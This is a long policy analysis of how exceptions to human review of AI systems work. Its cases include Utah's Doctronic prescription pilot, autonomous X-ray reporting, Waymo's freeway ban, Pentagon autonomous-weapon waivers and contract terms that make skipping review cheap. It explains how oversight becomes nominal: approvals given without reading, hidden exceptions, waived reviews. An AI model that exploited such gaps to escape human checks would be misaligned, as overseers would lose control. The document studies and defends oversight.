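The 97% score is biased in the system's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the system. That review could raise the score but not lower it. A second physician might have rejected some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that physicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. To show that, a second physician would have to review a random sample of all the cases without knowing the first one's answers.

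The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information that the system had collected. If the system had failed to ask about a fainting spell, the reviewer would have had no way to know about it. The state has started an independent review, which could address the reviewers' ties to the company. To catch information the system missed, reviewers would need to interview the patient again or check the patient's full medical record.

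Both kinds of error matter to patients. A needless referral delays a drug that somebody may need. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing a drug, including price and patients' choices, so it doesn't measure how many lives faster renewals would save.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the system approved every request on which physicians thought it too cautious, it would recommend about 81% for renewal, up from 72%. The office said it was in no hurry for that increase. Tuning would also change the system that physicians had reviewed, and the agreement does not require a changed system to return to phase one.

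### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They also objected to treating prescription renewals as routine paperwork, because each one is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works.

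The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Division and the AI office argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician approved every renewal in phase one. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that it should have written its letter in a public meeting.

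The state's answer is sound for phase one, when the worst a physician can do is approve carelessly, but it barely addresses phases two and three, which were the point of the pilot. The board would have had a stronger case if it had asked for a veto over the move to phase two, or for a published pass mark, instead of asking to suspend phase one, when the ordinary safeguard was still in place.

The board was clearly right about consultation. Doctronic's own proposal, which is part of the agreement, described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and promised to share results with it. Yet the board had no say before the launch. The office that approved the pilot has a legal mandate both to foster innovation and to protect the public, so it needed to involve someone whose only job was protecting the public.

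The objections changed the pilot. The May memorandum proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list and adding screening questions and regular physician visits for patients on certain blood thinners. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, have since come off the list. The office also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records or have a free video appointment. It decided against making this compulsory, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and many of them would have lost access. The board now has a working group that meets with the office regularly and comments on new proposals.

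The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its January launch, and the office has not announced a move to phase two since then. The agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in phase two, although Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases. The first 12 months ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but the office now says it may grant two and that any continuation needs a new decision.

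### Scope and liability

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford University, has raised concerns about "scope creep" in the pilot. Once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to make significant changes without the scrutiny that the first version received. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Mello also sees this happening across health care, where people agree to one use of AI and soon find that they have let in far more than they intended. She considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk. The state's slides name her among its advisers.

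Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company left out all injectable drugs for safety but hopes to add some, including drugs for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe. This would be authorised expansion if the office approved each addition on evidence about that kind of drug. A good record with tablets would not be enough, because injections allow other mistakes, such as a wrongly measured dose.

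Doctronic also has a commercial reason to leave phase one. It charged $4 per renewal at launch, and a physician has to review every case in phase one, so the company probably earns little or nothing until most renewals go through without that review.

Mello is also concerned that the contract leaves it unclear how far Doctronic is liable for injuries. The waiver covers only enforcement by the Division, so it does not stop patients from suing. But Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would nearly always be $200. In its memorandum, the office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability and must either insure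 themselves against medical claims involving AI or set aside their own funds. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has such insurance.

The physician's responsibility is less clear. The office says a practitioner is accountable for every renewal because each one carries a licensed physician's name. Under the agreement, however, the Division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber if they had no direct contact with the patient. This matters little in phase one, when a physician approves each case. In phase three, at least 90% of renewals would carry the name of a physician who had never reviewed them. An injured patient could sue the physician, the company or both, but Mello points out that courts have not yet settled who is responsible, mostly because no one has brought such a case.

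### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah approved other pilots before Doctronic had finished its own. It gave Legion Health permission to renew some psychiatric drugs, but the company's system may not handle antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy among the conditions that send a patient straight to a clinician.

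Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which Utah announced on 5 October 2026. August AI may renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness may draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists review at first. Nolla Health may diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe for it, so its system, unlike Doctronic's, may start a treatment. The headline of ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) highlights this change.

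The argument for moving quickly was again a shortage of providers. At the announcement, Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said that up to 40% of today's providers would retire by 2035 and that training had not kept up (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Intermountain and University of Utah Health signed agreements to test their own AI tools. The state mentioned about 40 further proposals in its slides for the medical board.

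Nolla's permission has firmer terms than Doctronic's.

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, acne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage | One physician approves each renewal | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| Test before the second stage | No pass mark in the signed agreement | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed exclusions, over hundreds of cases |
| Second stage | Physicians review every renewal afterwards | Physicians review cases weekly afterwards |
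| Third stage | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Going back | The office must decide to act | A severe injury, data breach or critical failure brings back full review |

Doctronic's 97% would meet Nolla's standard, but its 91% would not. A pass mark therefore means little unless the terms also define what counts as agreement and who measures it. The state has also moved towards this, and new proposals will go to outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

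The October pilots were in most respects not drift, although the programme went from renewals to first prescriptions before its first pilot had passed its first test. The state decided openly, published the terms and limited Nolla to prescribing creams and gels for adults. A wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong blood thinner, so Nolla's case does not depend on Doctronic's results. But officials have to read each new pilot's monthly reports, audit its figures and decide when it may advance. With 40 proposals waiting, the office could run short of reviewers, and officials would then be tempted to let systems advance on the companies' own numbers.

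### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Britain's shortage of radiologists supports a similar argument for chest X-rays. Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong. If software could pick out the clearly normal ones and report them without a radiologist, radiologists could spend their time on the rest. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which does this.

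Oxipit also introduces its software in stages. The software first runs on a hospital's old images to show how many it could have reported. It then reports new images while radiologists check its work, and finally reports normal images without their review. The hospital can therefore use results from its own patients to decide whether to allow that last step, and can easily reverse the decision by returning the images to the radiologists' queue.

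The best-known accuracy study is less reassuring than it sounds. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran AI reporting software on stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, and missed one of 617 with critical findings. In their original reports, radiologists had identified about 72% of the abnormal images, though they may have left out minor findings on purpose.

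But the software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images. Counting the ten abnormal images it missed, it would have issued 130 reports by itself, about one in 13 of them wrong. Radiologists would have had only 8.5% fewer images to read, and the ones removed would mostly have been the quickest. The reduction could be larger at a clinic with healthier patients, which would have more normal images to clear. Because the study used stored images, it can't show how doctors would have treated patients whose X-rays the software had wrongly called normal.

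British law is an obstacle to the last stage. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require a recorded clinical evaluation of each X-ray, and they are usually read as requiring a trained person, authorised by the employer, to make it. Under that reading, a hospital may use software to sort the queue or draft a report, but not to issue the final one. For the same reason, the medical director in the night-scan example could not approve the exception alone, however good the hospital's evidence.

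### Waymo's permits and the freeway bar

California has taken a driverless car company through more stages than Utah has taken Doctronic, over a much longer time. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may use public roads, first with a safety driver and then without one. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

Waymo received permission to test without a driver in October 2018. In August 2023, the commission let it sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. In March 2024, the commission extended the permission to Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula and freeways. Waymo then tested freeway driving with its own employees and opened it to the public in November 2025, more than a year and a half after it was allowed to.

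On 11 November 2026, California withdrew Waymo's permission to run driverless cars on freeways. Several Waymo cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to pass the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, its second such pause that year. California's ban did not cover city streets, where the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week one week later, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026).

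Waymo's best evidence, reported in the same article, is its calculation that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it counted as comparable, but a moderate error would not erase so large a gap. A general ban on the cars would probably have led to more injuries if their passengers had gone back to ordinary cars.

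The injury data aren't enough to decide the freeway question, though. The closure incidents caused no injuries, so they would not appear in those figures. An average over hundreds of millions of miles is also weak evidence about a situation that arose in few of them. Road workers on foot behind a closure depend on every driver obeying it, and a car at freeway speed could kill several of them. California could therefore accept the 82% figure and still be right to impose the bar.

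Because the permission was divided by type of road, the state could withdraw it for the roads where the cars had failed and keep it for those where they had a good record. With an all-or-nothing permit, officials would have had to choose between stopping half a million rides a week and leaving a few work sites at risk, and they might well have waited for an injury before acting.

By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Another hundred million ordinary miles would be poor evidence for lifting the restriction. California would learn more by sending the updated cars, with safety drivers on board, towards a few hundred staged road closures with different signs, cones and police vehicles, and counting how many closures the cars enter.

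## How urgent-need waivers work for autonomous weapons

Utah and California made companies pass tests before their systems could act alone. The US armed forces have a similar rule for autonomous weapons, which senior officials must approve before formal development and again before troops receive them. But in cases of "urgent military need", one official can waive both reviews.

The rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

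### What the directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon chooses the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon has a human "in the loop" and attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, as when a pilot fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. If its design lets an operator step in and stop an attack, it is also *operator-supervised*, with a human "on the loop".

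The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can meet the judgment standard by assessing the area and deciding to deploy the weapon, which then operates autonomously. The agency's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite news reports that it does.

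The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

The Pentagon's statements may add to the confusion. In June 2026 an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official was describing current practice, but the directive would allow a different practice.

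The directive sets firmer requirements in other areas. The armed forces must test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Trained operators must have a clear way to switch off the weapon's functions.

Three senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer applies.

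### Weapons that skip the review

Most exceptions to the review apply to whole categories of weapons, whether or not the need is urgent, as long as the armed forces use the weapons in the listed ways.

| Weapon and use | Senior review needed? |
| --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode intended to be autonomous | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a staffed base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft by intercepting a very fast or very large attack; equipment targets only | No |
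| Operator-supervised, defending deployed drones or other uncrewed vehicles; equipment targets only | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects people as targets | Yes, twice |

The exemption for bases and ships covers air defences such as the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which have an automatic mode for missiles that arrive too fast for a person to handle. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reports that the 2023 revision widened the exemptions in two ways. The supervisor of a defensive weapon no longer has to be in the same place as it, and supervised weapons may now defend uncrewed vehicles without a senior review.

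Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending". A drone deep in enemy territory could treat almost any nearby weapon as a threat to itself. The exemption covers only equipment as a target, but an enemy tank usually has people inside.

An enemy can also jam the link used for remote supervision. The supervisor then can't stop the weapon, but it probably still counts as operator-supervised because the definition depends on its design. Letting it fire could save a base whose communications have failed. It could also kill friendly forces by mistake, and Patriot launchers did fire in error in 2003.

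The Pentagon made these changes openly, so they are not simple drift. But Michael Horowitz, the official who presented them, called them minor clarifications and said they came when they did because the department must renew, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He cited no new evidence about how well people supervise such weapons from a distance.

A weapon can also move from semi-autonomous to autonomous use without any change to its hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. The directive bars commanders from switching such a weapon to a use outside its exemption without approval, but the boundary is unclear in places.

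Suppose an operator sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Under the directive, a type of tank is not a "specific target group", so the drones may not attack a tank just because it is that model. The directive leaves unclear whether they may find and attack the scattered tanks from the original formation. If commanders came to assume that this is allowed, semi-autonomous weapons would choose more of their own targets without anyone having asked for a waiver.

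### The waiver and the notice to Congress

One sentence of the directive allows any of the four reviewing officials to ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, to waive the reviews. An armed service that wants a weapon quickly therefore needs the support of only one reviewer, who can ask to bypass the other three.

The waiver removes only the check by senior officials outside the service that the directive's other requirements have been met. The duties to test the weapon, check that it is lawful and allow for human judgement appear in other parts of the directive and remain in force.

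The directive does not define "urgent military need" or limit how long a waiver lasts. President Trump's June order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), has a much tighter waiver, which lets agencies make exceptions to the order's requirement that they end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

| Part | Waiver of the weapons review | Waiver for a contract under the June memorandum |
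| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Urgent military need | The contract is necessary for national security |
| Approver | Deputy Secretary of Defense | A process set up by the head of the agency |
| Duration | No limit stated | At most one year |
| Record | Notice to Congress within 30 days, under a separate law | Written report to two presidential assistants within 30 days |
| Reversion | None stated | The exception ends with its term |

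The Secretary of Defense must now notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (reproduced in AGORA). The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified, but the Secretary may add a classified annex.

Under the law, Congress receives notice of a waiver but cannot veto it, and in an urgent case the fighting could be over before the notice arrives. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that if the Pentagon expects a waiver to last six months and then keeps it for three years, the law does not clearly require a second notice. The paper recommends a notice for every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

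Two earlier laws require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues warn that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in these reports.

Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress only of waivers. If the Pentagon decides that a weapon fits one of the exemptions, it must document that decision internally but does not have to notify Congress under that section. If Congress tracked only the number of waivers, it could therefore see zero while the exempt categories grew.

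### What is known about use

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. This could mean that no project had met the conditions for review, or that the Deputy Secretary had waived it for those that had. Many of the most autonomous projects were still experiments, which the directive does not cover until they enter formal development. The statement therefore does not prove that the Pentagon was avoiding its own review, or that the review worked.

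Later statements are less informative. In January 2023, when campaigners asked how the Pentagon had used the process, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it also knew of no official denial. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any of the most advanced AI models inside autonomous weapons, a use that Anthropic had refused to allow. None of these statements includes the number of reviews or waivers, so we can't calculate an exception rate from them.

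### The April doctrine and the June order

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from today's practice, in which a person starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

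This forecast does not authorise any weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and says that the military needs clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Still, doctrine shapes what officers plan and train for. If they expect to move from approving actions to monitoring them, they may ask for weapons that allow this, and reviewers will then face requests from units whose plans already assume approval.

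The June memorandum required an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a new version, so any changes are unknown. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without publishing it, as it did with the April doctrine.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. An annual review could let officials close a loophole within a year instead of ten, but it could just as easily let them loosen the rules every year. Congress may act first. According to Basumallik and colleagues, in July the House and Senate drafts of the next defence act both included rules on autonomous weapons. The Senate's rules were more detailed but left it unclear whether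 the urgent-need waiver would remain.

### Raising the cost of saying no

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, from passive sensors to weapons. Published accounts mention no change to Directive 3000.09, but many automatic defences against drones would fit the directive's exemptions. For those systems, the main checks before use are the ordinary approvals for safety, legality, radio frequencies and network security, and the memo changes how officials handle them.

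According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, officials must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the system. An official who refuses a request must sign a written explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the Secretary's office. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.

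A corrected copy dated 5 November also directs officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction mostly concerned which lawyers handle the legal reviews.

A simple calculation shows how this could change decisions without any change in the evidence. Suppose an official cares only about their own position. Let p be the chance that the system causes a serious accident, A the blame the official would suffer for it, and R the trouble of refusing the request. The official approves when

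p × A < R, or p < R/A.

In a made-up example, the official accepts a risk of up to 1% if the blame is 100 times as bad as the trouble of refusing. If signed explanations and calls from the Secretary's office make refusing five times as troublesome, the limit rises to 5%. The official would then approve some systems they used to refuse, although the systems are no safer.

The memo may be an improvement on the old arrangement, under which a reviewer could leave a request unanswered for months without personal consequences while drones flew over the base. The 1% limit may therefore have been far too strict. The best limit would depend on how the harm from delay compares with the harm from an accident. The memo makes officials think about delay, but it requires the same paperwork for a refusal whether the delay exposes a crowded air base or an empty warehouse.

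The memo requires a signed reason for a refusal, but published accounts mention no such requirement for an approval. The refusals go to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone equipment into use. Its spokesman said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). If the memo also required signed reasons for approvals, at least where testing was incomplete, the Pentagon could later compare mistaken approvals with mistaken refusals.

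The memo also tells officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. An approval with an end date is better than a permanent one on the same evidence, and it gives troops something to use in the meantime. But an interim approval need not have a fixed end date. And if renewal requests follow the same rules as other requests, officials have to sign an explanation to let an approval lapse but not to extend it. The medical director in the night-scan example faced the same imbalance in June, when extending the exception was easier than finding a radiologist.

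Reusing an earlier safety review is easier to defend. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that the services may not repeat a review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This leaves reviewers more time for new cases, but somebody has to notice when a change is material. For example, a weapon that proved safe over a desert range may be dangerous if it is moved next to a civilian airport.

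The memo affects how soon a base gets a counter-drone system but does not change the rules on when the base may fire it. Those rules had already become looser. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes an earlier memorandum, from December 2025, that gave commanders more discretion to act against drones. If more bases have the equipment, they will probably use it more often under the same rules.

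It is too soon after the memo to tell whether approvals have become careless. So far the public record contains only instructions, with no figures on refusals, renewals or accidents.

### The argument from speed and the fear of a nominal review

The case for autonomy is strongest when an attack is seconds away. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. If 60 drones reached a base within five minutes, a person approving every shot would have five seconds for each drone. Jamming can also cut the link to the operator, leaving a weapon that needs approval unable to fire.

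But this argument is about approving each shot, whereas the waiver removes a review of the weapon that would take place months or years earlier. The exemption for base defence already deals with the five-second problem. To justify a waiver, the Pentagon needs to argue instead that a new threat has appeared and troops need a weapon before officials can finish reviewing it. This could easily happen in a long war, since both sides keep changing their drones and jammers.

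The pressure from adversaries is real but hard to measure. CSIS says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, but elsewhere in the same paper it says nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish. Just Security's account of the Russian drone in question, the V2U, relies partly on Ukrainian intelligence. Even so, CSIS is right that waiting has a drawback, because an army that fields such weapons learns from each attack. It recommends that American forces gain this experience in exercises, which they can do without waiving the review. It also recommends that the directive cover the software that picks targets and directs many weapons at once, which would bring more systems under review.

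Critics expect human approval to become a formality. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The coding-agent tests give this fear some support, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But soldiers have training and far more at stake, so those figures don't apply to them.

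There is better evidence that military AI has too few people to oversee it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

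The survey shows a shortage of the staff who could prepare evidence for senior reviews of weapons. It does not show that those reviews are careless, because it covered only ten projects, some at an early stage, and the guidelines are not binding rules. Hegseth said in a January speech that moving too slowly is a greater risk to the country than imperfect AI. If understaffing makes reviews take too long, officials will have more cases in which the need looks urgent, and the Pentagon will have caused part of that urgency.

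The need for speed is a reason to use a weapon before its review is complete, but not to cancel the review. The Deputy Secretary could grant a 90-day waiver that lets troops use the weapon at once while officials complete the review, aided by results from the field. If the officials had not approved the weapon within the 90 days, permission to use it would lapse unless the Deputy Secretary signed a new waiver and told Congress why. The current directive allows these terms but does not require them.

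## How contract terms make an exception cheap or costly

Hegseth's counter-drone memo makes refusing a request more trouble than granting it. Contracts can similarly make refusing more expensive than granting. Four terms most affect how much human oversight takes place, even if they don't mention it: who pays for the human reviewers, whether payment depends on volume or speed, who bears the loss when an unreviewed action does harm, and who may change the permitted uses.

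### The price of one unreviewed report

Suppose the hospital in the night-scan example hires an outside company to report its X-rays. The company runs the AI system and employs the radiologists who check its drafts. An exception clause lets it release a report unchecked if a check would make the report late, and the company itself judges when that is so. The invented figures are:

- The hospital pays the company £20 per report.
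- A radiologist's check costs the company £8.
- A late report costs the company a £30 penalty, and one checked report in ten is late.
- One unchecked report in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that a radiologist would have caught. Such a mistake causes a loss of £20,000, but the contract limits the company's share to £2,000.

Let C be the cost of a check, q the chance that checking makes the report late, L the penalty, M the average loss the company pays per unchecked report, and F any fee for using the exception. The exception is the cheaper route when

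M + F < C + q × L.

Checking an ordinary report costs the company £8 + 0.1 × £30 = £11. Releasing it unchecked costs the company £2,000 ÷ 1,000 = £2 on average. The company therefore saves an average of £9 each time it reads the trigger loosely to skip a check, while the hospital and its patients bear the other £18 of the average loss.

| Cost to the company | Ordinary report | Report that a check would certainly make late |
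| --- | --- | --- |
| Check it | £11 | £38 |
| Release it unchecked, liability limited to £2,000 | £2 | £2 |
| Release it unchecked, full liability | £20 | £20 |
| Release it unchecked, limited liability plus a £10 fee | £12 | £12 |

Under limited liability, the company does best by releasing every report unchecked. Under full liability, it would check ordinary reports and use the exception only when a check would certainly cause a delay, which is the clause's purpose. Any fee between £9 and £36, such as £10, would have the same effect. This is also the best result for patients if the penalty roughly matches the harm a late report does to them.

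The fee also affects whether the company hires more radiologists. If the radiologists don't have time to check 50 of each night's reports, releasing those 50 unchecked costs the company £100 without the fee and £600 with it. Enough extra radiologist time to check them would cost £550, so the fee makes hiring slightly cheaper than using the exception. But if there are no radiologists to hire, the company will add the fee to its price.

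A cap limits how many reports the company can release unchecked. If the company handles 3,000 reports a month and may release 5% unchecked, it can save £9 on each of 150 reports, so it has a reason to use the whole allowance even in a quiet month. In a bad month it may run out, and urgent reports would then have to wait. The hospital may want to combine the cap with a fee, which discourages casual use.

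### How other terms undo the fee

The hospital could weaken the fee's effect by changing a different clause. If it raised the penalty for late reports to £100, checking an ordinary report would cost the company £18, while releasing it unchecked would still cost £12, including the fee. The company would then go back to using the exception routinely. The managers who negotiated the penalty might never have considered how it would affect review.

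Payment per report doesn't affect whether the company has a single report checked, because the company earns £20 either way. It matters when reviewers limit how many reports the company can take on. If its radiologists can check 100 a night, releasing another 50 unchecked under limited liability brings in £1,000 for an average loss of £100. The hospital could pay a fixed monthly sum instead, but the company would then gain little by handling extra reports on a busy night.

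If the hospital supplied the radiologists, a check would cost the company only the £3 average penalty, and a fee just above £1 would be enough. The hospital would then save £8 on every unchecked report. It would still lose overall by skipping checks, because it and its patients bear £18 of the average loss, but the saving would come before the loss.

A fee also gives the company a reason to hide exceptions. Paying a radiologist to click "approve" without reading might cost £1 per report, bringing the total to £3, compared with £12 for a declared exception. The log would then contain hardly any exceptions, as with the coding agents whose users approved nearly every request. The hospital would have to reread a sample of the approved reports as well as the unchecked ones. It should also spend the fees on those rereads, or it would earn money from every exception it allowed.

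### Who pays for the harm

A limit on liability, such as Doctronic's original $200 limit on claims in Utah, can make an exception cheap even when the supplier knows that its system makes mistakes.

Insurance can have a similar effect. If the reporting company accepted full liability but its insurer paid every claim, an unchecked mistake would cost the company nothing until the insurer raised the premium. The insurer could restore the £20 by refusing to cover reports that no radiologist had approved. It could also base the premium on the exception rate, so that the company paid more as it used the exception more often, even before anyone was hurt.

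An insurer that excluded every claim involving AI would give the company less reason to have a radiologist check reports, because the company would be uninsured either way. The company would still benefit from checking, since checked reports contain fewer mistakes. An insurer that required human approval for cover would give it a stronger reason to check, but might reward a signature instead of a careful reading. The insurer would have to define a review in the policy, for example by requiring the radiologist to open the image and write a finding before seeing the system's draft.

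The contract may also leave people who never signed it to bear the loss. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. That statement covers who must obey the law of war, but not what a supplier owes if its model picks out the wrong building.

These figures show which way each term would push a supplier that considers only its costs. Real suppliers also care about their reputation and their patients, so the example can't show how strongly they would respond.

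### The dispute over Claude's permitted uses

The hospital's contract must also specify who may add chest X-rays or head scans to the exception. If the company could add them by sending a notice, the permission could widen without the medical director deciding anything. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this kind of term.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The military's terms were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

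That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

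The Pentagon argued that the military, acting within the law, decides how to fight, and that no supplier should hold a veto. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline to work with it, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

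Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to the limits. He described this as giving Anthropic an approval role in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

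If Michael's account is right, his objection was strong. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and the company would know little about the situation. But the two sides could have written the emergency terms in advance. Those terms could have let a commander declare an emergency, act at once and explain the decision afterwards, as "break-glass" access lets clinicians do with patient records.

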